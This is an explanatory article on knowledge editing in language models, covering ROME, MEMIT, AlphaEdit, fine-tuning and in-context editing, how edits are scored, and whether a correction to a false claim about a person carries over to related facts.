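# Do corrections to facts about a person in a language model carry over to related beliefs and inferences?

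## What a correction to one fact about a person should change

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model answers about one fact without retraining it from scratch. Developers use it when a fact has gone out of date or when the model's answer was always false. Some of the false answers are about living people. Developers can check fairly easily whether an edit has removed the old answer, but it is much harder to find out whether the other answers that depended on it are gone too.

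Suppose a language model falsely answers that Marta Vell, an invented mayor who is in her third term and has no criminal record, was convicted of taking bribes in 2021. When asked for more, it answers that she resigned within the week and spent eighteen months in prison. It also advises against appointing her to any public office and includes her when a user asks for a list of mayors with convictions. The developer then edits the model so that it answers no to "Does Marta Vell have a criminal conviction?" A person who learned this would immediately stop believing that she went to prison, take her off the list and at least doubt that she resigned. Whether the model's other answers change in the same way depends partly on how it came to give the false answer and partly on how the developer made the edit.

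### How a model states facts without a database

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. It turns words into numbers, then multiplies and adds them, layer after layer, using another set of numbers called weights. Even a small model has several billion weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions fit an enormous body of text. Nobody types in facts, and there is no record headed "Vell, Marta" that a developer could open and correct.

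Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, compare the process to lossy compression, which keeps only some of the training text in the weights. They trained small models on invented biographies, each with a name and six attributes such as birthplace and employer. The models first learned which values were common overall. Their progress then stalled for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before they learned to link particular values to particular names. As soon as the models had learned anything about individuals, they also gave confident wrong answers about people absent from the training text. This suggests that Vell's conviction may have arisen because the training text holds very little about her and a great deal about mayors and bribes.

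A few models of 2026 do contain something like a look-up table, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *EngramEdit*). But the entries are learned numbers tied to short runs of text, and one entry serves many unrelated facts, so a developer still cannot delete an entry for just one person.

Researchers write a single fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami), an example from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023). An edit keeps the subject and relation and supplies a new object. The paper distinguishes modifying a fact the model already has from adding one it lacks, and the mayor's case fits neither description well. (Marta Vell, criminal conviction, bribery) has to become (Marta Vell, criminal conviction, none), which records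 an absence where most edits supply a new name. And if the model guessed the conviction, its weights may hold no such triple to overwrite. Triples are the researchers' notation, and a network need not store its facts in that form.

### Locate-and-edit, fine-tuning and in-context editing

Locate-and-edit methods, of which ROME and MEMIT are the best known, find the weights that appear to hold a fact and rewrite only those. In the general recipe that Cai and colleagues describe, the software first searches, without changing any weights, for a change to the model's internal signal that produces the new answer, typically at the last word of the subject's name. It then computes an adjustment to one layer's weights so that the model produces the changed signal on its own. For Vell, the developer would need to supply little more than a sentence about her record and the desired answer.

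Fine-tuning resumes training on new text. The text may be only the new statement and a few rewordings. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a second model instead writes thousands of documents, such as news stories and textbook passages, as if the new fact were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 such documents in one run and mixed in as many ordinary web pages, because without those pages the model mentioned the new fact when answering unrelated questions. Fine-tuning isn't limited to chosen weights, and it may damage the model's knowledge of other facts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new individuals, the models' knowledge of the earlier ones quickly deteriorated.

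In-context editing leaves the weights as they are and states the new fact in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Cohen and colleagues put "Imagine that" and the new fact in front of each question. This takes little compute, but the model returns to the old claim as soon as a prompt omits the new fact. The model may also not treat the statement as true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in the prompt of a model with eight billion weights. When the model went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as the source, and a readout of its internal activity still turned up words such as "false" and "wrong". A model might well accept a true statement about Vell more readily.

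### Three scores, and what they leave out

Papers on editing usually report three scores. Efficacy is the rate at which the edited model gives the new answer to the edited question. Generalization is the same rate for rewordings of that question. In the example from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), a model edited on "Who is the president of Mexico?" should also give the new name for "Who currently leads Mexico?" Specificity is the share of unrelated facts that the edit leaves unchanged. Some papers call these scores reliability, generality and locality.

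The standard for a successful edit can be low. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) counts an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one. A model that gives the new answer, "no conviction", a 2% probability and the old answer, "bribery", 1% would pass, although users might see a third answer.

An editing method can score high on all three measures. One common test set, CounterFact, consists of deliberately false edits, such as moving the Louvre to Rome. On it, the method of Cai and colleagues, which changes only the look-up memory, scored 99.5% on efficacy, 97.0% on generalization and 85.2% on specificity, compared with 86.8% on specificity for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 94.9% on efficacy but only 43.8% on specificity. None of the three measures tests whether a model can reason with the new facts, so Cai and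 colleagues tested that separately.

So Vell's model could deny the conviction in every wording, keep all its other facts in order, and still give the length of her prison sentence. Experiments show something close to this. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned three models of seven to eight billion weights on new facts such as a person's citizenship. The models recalled the new fact 97 to 100% of the time, but when asked in one go for something that depended on it, such as the head of state of that person's country, they were right about 30% of the time. That should be compared with the unedited models, which were right on only 51 to 55% of the same chains of facts, so the edit removed a good part of an ability that was modest to begin with. The fine-tuned models also kept only 26 to 42% of their correct answers about the same relation for other people, so they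 would have failed on specificity. ROME disturbs other facts less but does no better on such chains. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, report a repair that adds at least 15.5 percentage points on two-step questions, an increase of 96%, which puts the starting accuracy near 16%.

### What follows, what becomes likelier, and what stays

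The target fact of an edit is the fact it is meant to install. In the example of the mayor, this is "Marta Vell has no criminal conviction". Other questions relate to the target fact in one of four ways.

| Relation to the target fact | Example | Answer after a sound correction | Do the usual scores include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Has a court ever found Marta Vell guilty of a crime? | No | Yes |
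| Entailed fact | How long was her prison sentence? | She received none | No |
| Entailed fact | Which mayors have criminal convictions? | A list without her | No |
| Fact that becomes likelier | Did she stay in office after 2021? | Probably | No |
| Unrelated fact | Which town is she mayor of? | Orrin, as before | Yes |

An entailed fact is one that must be true if the target fact and the model's other facts are true. A prison sentence requires a conviction, so a correction that removes the conviction should also remove the sentence. The mayor may still have resigned, because mayors resign for many reasons and the absence of a verdict rules out only one of them. The correction also removes the main ground for the warning about her fitness for office, but it doesn't show whether she is competent. It should shift the probability of answers about her resignation and fitness, and a yes-or-no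 test measures that shift poorly.

The line between the two is easy to blur. Cohen and colleagues, who call the set of triples that must change the ripple effect of an edit, illustrate it with Messi's move to a new team, which also alters his league and his country of residence. The league does follow, given which league the team plays in. The country of residence is strictly only likely, since a player can live across a border. (Some writers use "ripple effects" for unwanted side effects instead, among them Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*.)

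The phrase "the model's other facts" raises a further difficulty. The model also answers that Vell spent eighteen months in prison for bribery, which implies that she was convicted and so contradicts the target fact. Logic alone does not settle which of the two to give up. A developer who corrects a false claim intends to keep the new fact, so "other facts" has to exclude those that rested on the old claim. A person can usually tell which facts those are. This is less clear in a network, because the weights may encode the prison term independently of the verdict.

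Even a careful reasoner will find some consequences open. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which leaves unclear whether the length of the year changes or something preserves it. They addressed this by writing several paragraphs that describe a world in which the new fact holds, then training on documents consistent with that description. For Vell, the equivalent would be to state outright that she never resigned and is still in office.

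### From patch to world model

A patch changes a model's answers only to the edited question and close rewordings of it. A world model is the set of linked facts that a model uses consistently across questions, tasks and reasoning. Most edits fall somewhere between a patch and a change to the world model, and where each one falls has to be determined by observation.

The obvious test is to ask questions whose answers follow from the corrected fact. It matters whether the model may write out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought), because writing the new fact down gives it a second chance to use it. Another test is to show the model the old answer next to the new one. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, using an edited eight-billion-weight model. After an editing method called RLEdit, the model wrote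 the new answer 72.5% of the time when it answered freely, but picked it from the list only 41.9% of the time, against 33.7% for the unedited model, so the edit was close to a pure patch. Another method, AlphaEdit, showed no such gap (78.0% and 79.4%), but it did more damage to unrelated facts.

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for the degree to which an installed fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. They judge it by whether the model uses the fact in other tasks, whether the fact survives challenge, and how the model represents it internally. For instance, a model that has taken in a false baking temperature of 450°F should use it when a user asks for smart-oven code. Comparable tests for the mayor would be asking for a voters' guide to Orrin, asking for a background note for a charity that wants her on its board, or insisting that the newspapers reported the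 verdict. To test the internal representation, researchers train a small classifier on the model's activity to separate true statements from false ones, then check how it classifies the new fact.

With Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, Slocum and colleagues found that locate-and-edit did poorly throughout. Prompting carried the fact into other tasks, but the model gave it up under pressure. Synthetic documents did well on both counts, except with facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Because the same model can look different from one test to the next, one observation is not enough to place an edit on the scale.

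### Most experiments install a falsehood

These were all false facts, as is usual in this field. CounterFact consists of falsehoods, as do two of the three parts of the test set by Cohen and colleagues, where an edit might make London the capital of France. The third part adds true but recent facts, which the models mostly lacked. False targets are convenient because the model is unlikely to have them already. But people who complain about a false claim want it replaced with a true one, and results from inserting false facts may not carry over to that case.

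There is reason to expect corrections to carry over better than inserted falsehoods. A falsehood conflicts with what else the model has learned about France or the Louvre, while a true statement about Vell may agree with what it has already learned, such as reports of her third term. The finding that implausible facts are harder to insert also supports this. But the model will have learned few such supporting facts about a little-known person, and it may have learned other claims that agree with the false one.

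The most direct evidence, from *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is discouraging. Huang and colleagues found that older test sets didn't check whether the model was wrong before the edit, and that Llama2-7B already answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three of them correctly. They collected questions that each model got wrong and edited in the true answers. One kind of fine-tuning that had scored near 100% on the older sets now corrected only about 60% of the errors in two of the three models. Most methods did no better than the unedited model, and often did worse, on questions that required a further step, such as where OpenAI's chief scientist was born after an edit had changed the name from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki. In-context editing helped marginally at most. The unedited models also got some of these multi-step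 questions right while failing the simple one, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised those answers separately. If so, correcting the simple answer would leave the others unchanged.

Correcting the same facts repeatedly can make the corrections less effective. Gu and colleagues edited 1,000 true answers into a model, replaced them with false ones, then edited the true ones back in. With AlphaEdit, the most effective of the three methods they used, the model chose the true answer 79.4% of the time after the first round and 56.8% after the last.

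## Marie Curie and krypton: how ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact, and what they leave in place

AlphaEdit, whose corrections weakened when Gu and colleagues repeated them, refines an older locate-and-edit method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, designed ROME partly to find out where a language model stores its facts. They reasoned that if rewriting one small part of the network changes a fact, that part probably holds it. ROME rewrites that part with a single formula, and a version small enough to work out by hand shows which other facts an edit can change.

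*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of edit with Marie Curie. The model completes "Marie Curie discovered" with "radium" before the edit and "krypton" after it.

### Finding where the answer comes from

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part copies in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, the word "discovered" in "Marie Curie discovered" has no effect on the vector for "Curie".

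To find which of these vectors matter for recalling a fact, Meng and colleagues used a procedure they call causal tracing. They took GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", and ran the model on each statement in three ways:

- In the clean run, the model completed the sentence normally, and they recorded every internal vector.
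- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.
- In the restoration run, they added the same noise but put one of the recorded vectors back, and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

The last token of the prompt stood out in the late layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there. The last token of the subject's name also stood out, in the middle layers. Restoring that token's vector at layer 15 brought back 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward part, whose contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

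Based on this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has learned about it, and that attention in the later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. To test this, they tried the edit at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the name, and carried over to rewordings best at the 18th layer, close to the layers identified by tracing. Researchers still dispute how well tracing shows where to edit, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between tracing and editing.

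### The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

A feed-forward layer contains two weight matrices. One turns a token's vector into another vector, the key k. The other, W, multiplies k to give a value, v = Wk, which the model adds to the token's vector. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed treating this as a memory, conjecturing that each key matches a pattern in the text and each value represents the words likely to come next.

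Meng and colleagues treat the whole of W as the memory. Multiplying W by the key for Marie Curie gives what the layer stores about her, and the key for the Space Needle works the same way. Because the same numbers in W are used for every subject, a change meant for one person can affect others.

ROME needs a key for the subject and a new value to go with it. It computes the key by placing the name after 50 short random snippets of text and averaging the input to W at the last token of the name. The result, k*, represents Marie Curie in general rather than her discoveries in particular, so the layer will receive much the same key when a user asks about her birthplace or her husband.

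To get the new value, ROME keeps the weights fixed and searches for a vector, v*, that makes "krypton" as probable as possible when v* replaces the layer's output at "Curie". The search is also meant to keep the model's completion of "Marie Curie is a" unchanged, so that she remains a physicist.

### The rank-one update

The last step changes W so that the key k* returns the value v*:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

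The symbols are:

- W is the layer's second weight matrix before the edit, and W′ is the same matrix afterwards.
- k* is the key for the person, and v* is the new value.
- Wk* is the value the layer used to return for that key, so v* − Wk* is the difference that the edit has to make up.
- C is a matrix that summarises which directions keys usually point in. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
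- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

The top of the fraction is a column, v* − Wk*, multiplied by a row, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The product is a matrix of the same shape as W, called "rank-one" because it is made from one column and one row (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025). The bottom is a single number that scales the change so that the edited matrix maps k* exactly to v*.

Multiplying W′ by any key k shows what the edit does to every other subject:

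W′k = Wk + s(k)(v* − Wk*), where s(k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The number s(k) measures how much a key k overlaps with the edited key k*. For k*, it is 1, so the layer returns v*. For a key with no overlap, it is 0, and the layer returns its original output. When s(k) is between 0 and 1, the output shifts by that fraction of v* − Wk*.

This tightly limits what the edited layer can do for related facts. Because the update contains only one column, the layer can only push another person's value towards or away from krypton, by more or less. If the edit ought to change the model's answer about that person in some other way, the layer cannot make that change.

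### A worked example with two numbers

Real keys have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Let the key for Marie Curie be k* = (1, 0) and the new value be v* = (0, 2).

Before the edit, the layer returns Wk* = (1, 0), so the edit must add (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2) to this output. Since C is the identity, C⁻¹k* is (1, 0), and the denominator is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The change to W is therefore the column (−1, 2) times the row (1, 0), which is a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0). Adding it to W gives W′, with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

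Three keys show what has happened:

- Marie Curie's key, (1, 0), now returns (0, 2), as intended.
- The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). It is at right angles to Curie's key, so s(k) is 0.
- The key (0.6, 0.8) used to return (0.6, 0.8). It overlaps with Curie's key by 0.6, so its output moves by 0.6 × (−1, 2) = (−0.6, 1.2), and it now returns (0, 2).

So the third key returns exactly the value that the edit installed for Marie Curie. The match is exact because of the numbers chosen, but they aren't the reason the output moves towards the new value.

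Suppose the key for krypton is (0, 1) and the key for a name that the model represents similarly to Marie Curie's, perhaps Pierre Curie's, is (0.6, 0.8). If Marie Curie discovered krypton, then William Ramsay and Morris Travers did not, so the krypton entry ought to change. The edit leaves it as it was. The edit does change the entry for the similar name, whether or not it implies anything about that person. Edits of this kind spread to names that the model represents similarly to the edited name, and those aren't necessarily the names whose facts logically depend on the edit.

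The matrix C reduces the unwanted part of this. If keys like (0.6, 0.8) were very common in the Wikipedia sample, C⁻¹ would turn the update away from them. In practice, a single ROME edit has little effect on neighbouring facts. Meng and colleagues tested this on 7,500 records of CounterFact, which include questions about other subjects that share the old answer. The unedited GPT-2 XL gave the right answer the higher probability on 78.1% of these questions. After a ROME edit the figure was 75.4%, and after ordinary fine-tuning it was 40.4%.

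### Which related facts the edit can reach

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that editing a fact stored under one name does not change facts stored under another. They treat "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as separate associations, so changing both takes two edits. Likewise, ROME changes how the model completes "Marie Curie discovered", but changing "Krypton was discovered by" takes a separate edit because that prompt starts from the key for krypton.

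An edit is more likely to carry over to other facts about the same person, since the changed value is present whenever the model reads that name. In one example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to state that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine. Before the edit, the model wrote that he often collaborated with his wife, Marie Curie, on radiation research. Afterwards it wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had clearly changed more than his field. But a career in medicine doesn't imply either of the new claims, and the model also dropped a true statement about his work with his wife for no reason that followed from the edit. Meng and colleagues warn that after a successful edit, the model "will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence".

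For Marta Vell, this suggests a mixed result. A question about the length of her prison sentence contains her name, so the edited value will be present when the model answers. But the search for v* optimized only the answer about the conviction, so the model may drop the prison sentence, repeat it, or make up another punishment. A request for a list of mayors with convictions doesn't contain her name, so the edit takes effect only if her name comes up while the model writes the list.

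The safeguard in the search for v* could also hinder a correction, because it favours values that leave the model's completion of "Marta Vell is a" unchanged. That is sensible when the original description is right, but if the model completes the phrase with "disgraced former mayor", the safeguard protects part of the false claim that the developer wants to remove. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false edits to mostly accurate descriptions, so their scores don't measure how much this hinders corrections.

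### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME changes one fact at a time, and a second edit can disturb the first. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), who introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied ROME edits one after another to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Quality began to fall at 32 edits. After 10,000 edits, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 50.2% of cases, no better than chance.

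MEMIT differs from ROME in two ways. It spreads each change over several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J), starting with the lowest and asking each for an equal share of what remains. And it no longer requires every key to return its new value exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two methods' objectives: ROME imposes an equality, while MEMIT looks for the best compromise between all the new facts and the old ones, measured by squared error. In each layer the change is

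Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts side by side, R holds the differences still to make up, and C₀ is the Wikipedia summary of existing keys multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to protect them. With a single new fact and C₀ equal to the identity, the two-number example gives (0.5, 1) for Marie Curie's key, halfway between the old value (1, 0) and the new one (0, 2).

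After 10,000 simultaneous edits from CounterFact, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the original 98.9% of the time, and 88.6% of the time when the prompt was reworded. Specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Some relations were harder to change than others, and every method in the comparison did poorly on the sport an athlete plays. The MEMIT paper also includes a test closer to a real correction, which inserts 10,000 true facts from a question-answering dataset called zsRE. These edits raised the model's accuracy from 26.4% to 96.7%.

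MEMIT works at a larger scale, but its edits still apply in only one direction. Meng and colleagues state in the MEMIT paper that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. MEMIT makes it practical for a developer to submit the reverse statements and other consequences in one batch, but then the developer, rather than the model, has worked out the consequences. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that when edits are made one at a time, scores for neighbouring facts decline continuously under both ROME and MEMIT.

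### AlphaEdit: protecting what is already there

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces MEMIT's compromise with a stricter rule. It collects the keys for 100,000 Wikipedia triples, finds the directions in which these keys have almost no component (their null space), and allows the update to act only in those directions. If K₀ holds the protected keys and P is the matrix that keeps only the null-space part of a key, then ΔPK₀ = 0, and so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀. The layer therefore returns the same values for the protected facts as before. When a developer makes a series of edits, a further term discourages each one from disturbing the previous ones.

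The table shows all three methods applied to the two-number layer. The calculations treat MEMIT as if it edited one layer, assume that AlphaEdit protects only the key (0.6, 0.8), and leave out a small stabilising term in AlphaEdit's formula.

| Key | Before the edit | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited name | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, −0.5) |
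| (0.6, 0.8), a similar name | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) | (0.3, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |

AlphaEdit installs the new value in full and keeps the similar name intact, but it now disturbs the unrelated key, which was not on the protected list. With only two dimensions, it has to disturb something. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for edits, but still a limited amount.

This may help explain a gap between AlphaEdit's theory and its scores. Fang and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit leaves the protected knowledge unchanged, but when they made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3 8B, specificity fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. That was much better than MEMIT (51.6%) or ROME (49.4%), but the protection evidently didn't cover all the neighbouring facts. The null space is also approximate, because real keys leave no direction completely empty, so the method has to set a threshold for which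 directions count as empty.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores with the original code and models. When they extended the tests beyond the original 3,000 edits, performance began to degrade after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage was also uneven on newer model families. One of the scores they could not reproduce is consistency, which compares text that the edited model writes about the subject with a reference text that fits the new fact. Fang and colleagues reported a rise from 24.1 to 32.4 on LLaMA3 8B, but in the reproduction the score was 3.55 before editing and 3.44 after. Suresh and Hariharan treat this discrepancy as an open issue and don't call it an error. The discrepancy matters here because, of the five usual CounterFact scores, consistency comes closest to measuring whether the new fact has altered anything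 beyond the edited question.

Protecting facts can also conflict with updating the consequences of an edit. If "Krypton was discovered by William Ramsay" is among the protected triples, AlphaEdit holds that entry fixed while making Marie Curie the discoverer of krypton. The formula does not distinguish facts that should change with the edit from facts that should stay the same, so better protection can lead to more contradictions.

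### One mask that reverses most edits

These methods are based on the assumption that an edit replaces the old value with a new one. Holmov and colleagues suspected that the old answer survives elsewhere in the network and that the edit only outweighs it. They tested this on GPT-2 XL and two newer models, LLaMA-3.2 (three billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (seven billion).

For ROME, they made 3,000 CounterFact edits, each to a fresh copy of the model's weights. They then trained a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same shape as the edited matrix, where a one keeps the weight in that position and a zero deletes it. The training objective favoured making the old answer more probable than the new one, and penalised deleting many weights or changing the model's predictions more generally. They then tested the finished mask on 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, they used one batch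 of 1,000 edits for training and 1,000 others for testing, and masked only one of the edited layers.

| Method | Model | Weights deleted from the masked layer | Test edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% |

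Here "reversed" means only that the old answer was again more probable than the new one. In 60 to 78% of the test edits, the model's top prediction also matched the unedited model's. Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in 0 to 7% of cases. The mask also reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 on ten kinds of relation that were absent from its training.

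This is good evidence that the old answers survive. The mask only deletes weights and was not trained on the test facts, so it cannot have supplied "radium". The old answer must come from the weights that remain.

Holmov and colleagues also examined how the edits override the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the signal from the edited layer about 35 times as strong as before. Attention in later layers then picked up this signal far more than usual, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as they had for the original fact. The mask removed the excess attention. The pattern in the newer LLaMA-3.2 was similar but weaker. There, the new answer usually became more probable than the old one after a ROME edit, but its average probability was only about 0.0002, compared with 0.87 in GPT-2 XL.

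In a further experiment, they kept the mask in place while ROME made its edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the weights that the mask deletes. This is too strong as a general claim, because 38% of the edits still succeeded. Deleting a tenth of a layer's weights might also hamper any attempt to write to that layer, whatever the mechanism.

The main result has another possible explanation. When Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, they conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any given fact. If training leaves traces of the same fact in several layers, ROME might truly overwrite the trace in one layer while the others survive. The mask would then bring back the old answer by silencing the overwritten layer. This experiment cannot easily separate the two explanations, but under either one, someone who wants a false claim gone is left with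 an old answer that is still recoverable most of the time.

### Answer tokens and multiple-choice questions

Gu and colleagues tested the same suspicion by changing how they questioned the edited models. They call the problem surface compliance, meaning that the model gives the new answer when it answers freely but doesn't choose it when the old answer is also an option. They used 1,000 questions from zsRE and, unlike Holmov and colleagues, replaced the model's own answers with true ones. For example, when asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answered "Aubert" and, asked for background, described 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope. The edit was to replace "Aubert" with the right name, John Russell Hind.

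They first showed that a common way of scoring edits inflates the results. In teacher forcing, the scorer supplies the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether the model predicts the next token. Once the scorer has supplied "John Russell", the model may well produce "Hind", even if on its own it would have begun with a different name. AlphaEdit scored 96.16% with teacher forcing but 78.00% when the model had to produce the whole answer itself. UltraEdit, another editing method, fell from 89.88% to 58.50%. People's names often run to several tokens, so scores for corrections that replace one person with another are particularly prone to this inflation.

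UltraEdit did even worse than RLEdit on the multiple-choice test, which sometimes included an "uncertain" option. It chose the correct answer 37.3% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the unedited model. But AlphaEdit mostly passed, so the results do not support the claim that editing in general produces only surface compliance.

AlphaEdit's edits mostly failed when the prompt argued for the old answer. Before editing, Gu and colleagues had the model write short passages supporting its original answers. When they put these passages before the questions, the edited model's rate of choosing the correct answer fell from 79.4% to 5.9%. That was worse than the unedited model, which chose the correct answer 14.0% of the time with the same passages.

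That result is consistent with the old answer remaining in the model beneath the new one, but it is weak evidence of this because models tend to follow whatever the prompt contains. Passages in favour of the correct answer raised the unedited model's score from 33.7% to 88.5%, which doesn't show that its original answers were superficial. The result still matters in practice, because if someone pastes an old article about Marta Vell's supposed conviction into the prompt, the model may return to the false claim even though the correction worked well when tested by itself.

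### Does survival of the old fact explain why consequences don't follow?

Holmov and colleagues conclude from the mask that ROME and MEMIT edits fail to reach related facts because they suppress the old fact without erasing it. This would trace two complaints about locate-and-edit to one cause, but their experiments measure only the edited fact and its reversal. They take the failure on related facts from earlier work, and don't test whether edits carry over less when the old fact survives more strongly.

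The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise, because even complete erasure would leave the model with the same contradiction. Suppose an edit erased every trace of "radium" from what the model stores under Marie Curie's name. A question about who discovered krypton would still start from the key for krypton, which returns William Ramsay as before. In the two-number example, ROME replaces the value for (1, 0) completely, with no suppression, and the value for (0, 1) still doesn't change.

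Suppressing the old fact without erasing it also needn't stop the model from drawing the consequences of the new one. In-context editing erases nothing, yet it did best on entailed facts in the tests by Cohen and colleagues, ahead of ROME and MEMIT. Success seems to depend on whether the new fact is available when the model works out the next answer. ROME makes it available when the model reads one particular name.

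Survival of the old fact would better explain why edits come undone. If "radium" is still in the network, then a change in the wording, a passage in the prompt or further training might make the model give that answer again. The old fact could also interfere with consequences, for instance when a later layer uses it directly. To test this, one could edit a large set of facts, measure how easily the old answer returns for each, and check whether the easily reversed edits are also those whose consequences fail. Neither Holmov and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues did this.

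The two studies' results also cannot simply be combined, because no editing method appears in both. Holmov and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT and left AlphaEdit for future work, while Gu and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. AlphaEdit changes the same kind of matrix by a closely related formula, so it may well produce the same excess attention, but its good score on the multiple-choice test is a reason not to assume so.

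All the models in these experiments are small by present standards. They range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, because Gu and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger ones. One of their methods needs about 80 gigabytes of memory for a model of that size. A larger model may store each fact in more places, which would make a change to a few layers easier to undo, or it may connect its facts better, so that a change carries over to more of them. AlphaEdit has been tested on at least one much larger model. It was the locate-and-edit method in Slocum and colleagues' measurements of belief depth in Llama 3.3 70B, and it did poorly.

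## Giving Prince a new sibling: the RippleEdits tests

ROME and MEMIT make a new fact available when the model reads one particular name. To find out how much else changes, Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a set of edits, each paired with questions about related facts. Their main example is the musician Prince, who had a sister, Tyka Nelson. The edit gives him another sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

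Giving Prince a new sibling is a false edit, but it should change few other facts. If an edit moved Rome to France, the model would also have to change the country of the Colosseum, the language people speak in Rome and much else. Cohen and colleagues call the number of facts that an edit ought to change its severity. They expect severity to be higher for famous people and places, which appear more often in the training text.

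### Six tests for one edit

| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Nicholas Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
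| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Logical generalization covers facts that follow from a relation's logical properties. "Sibling" is symmetric, so if Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling, Prince is also Nicholas Carminowe's sibling. "Location" is transitive, so if a building is in a city and the city is in a country, the building is in that country.

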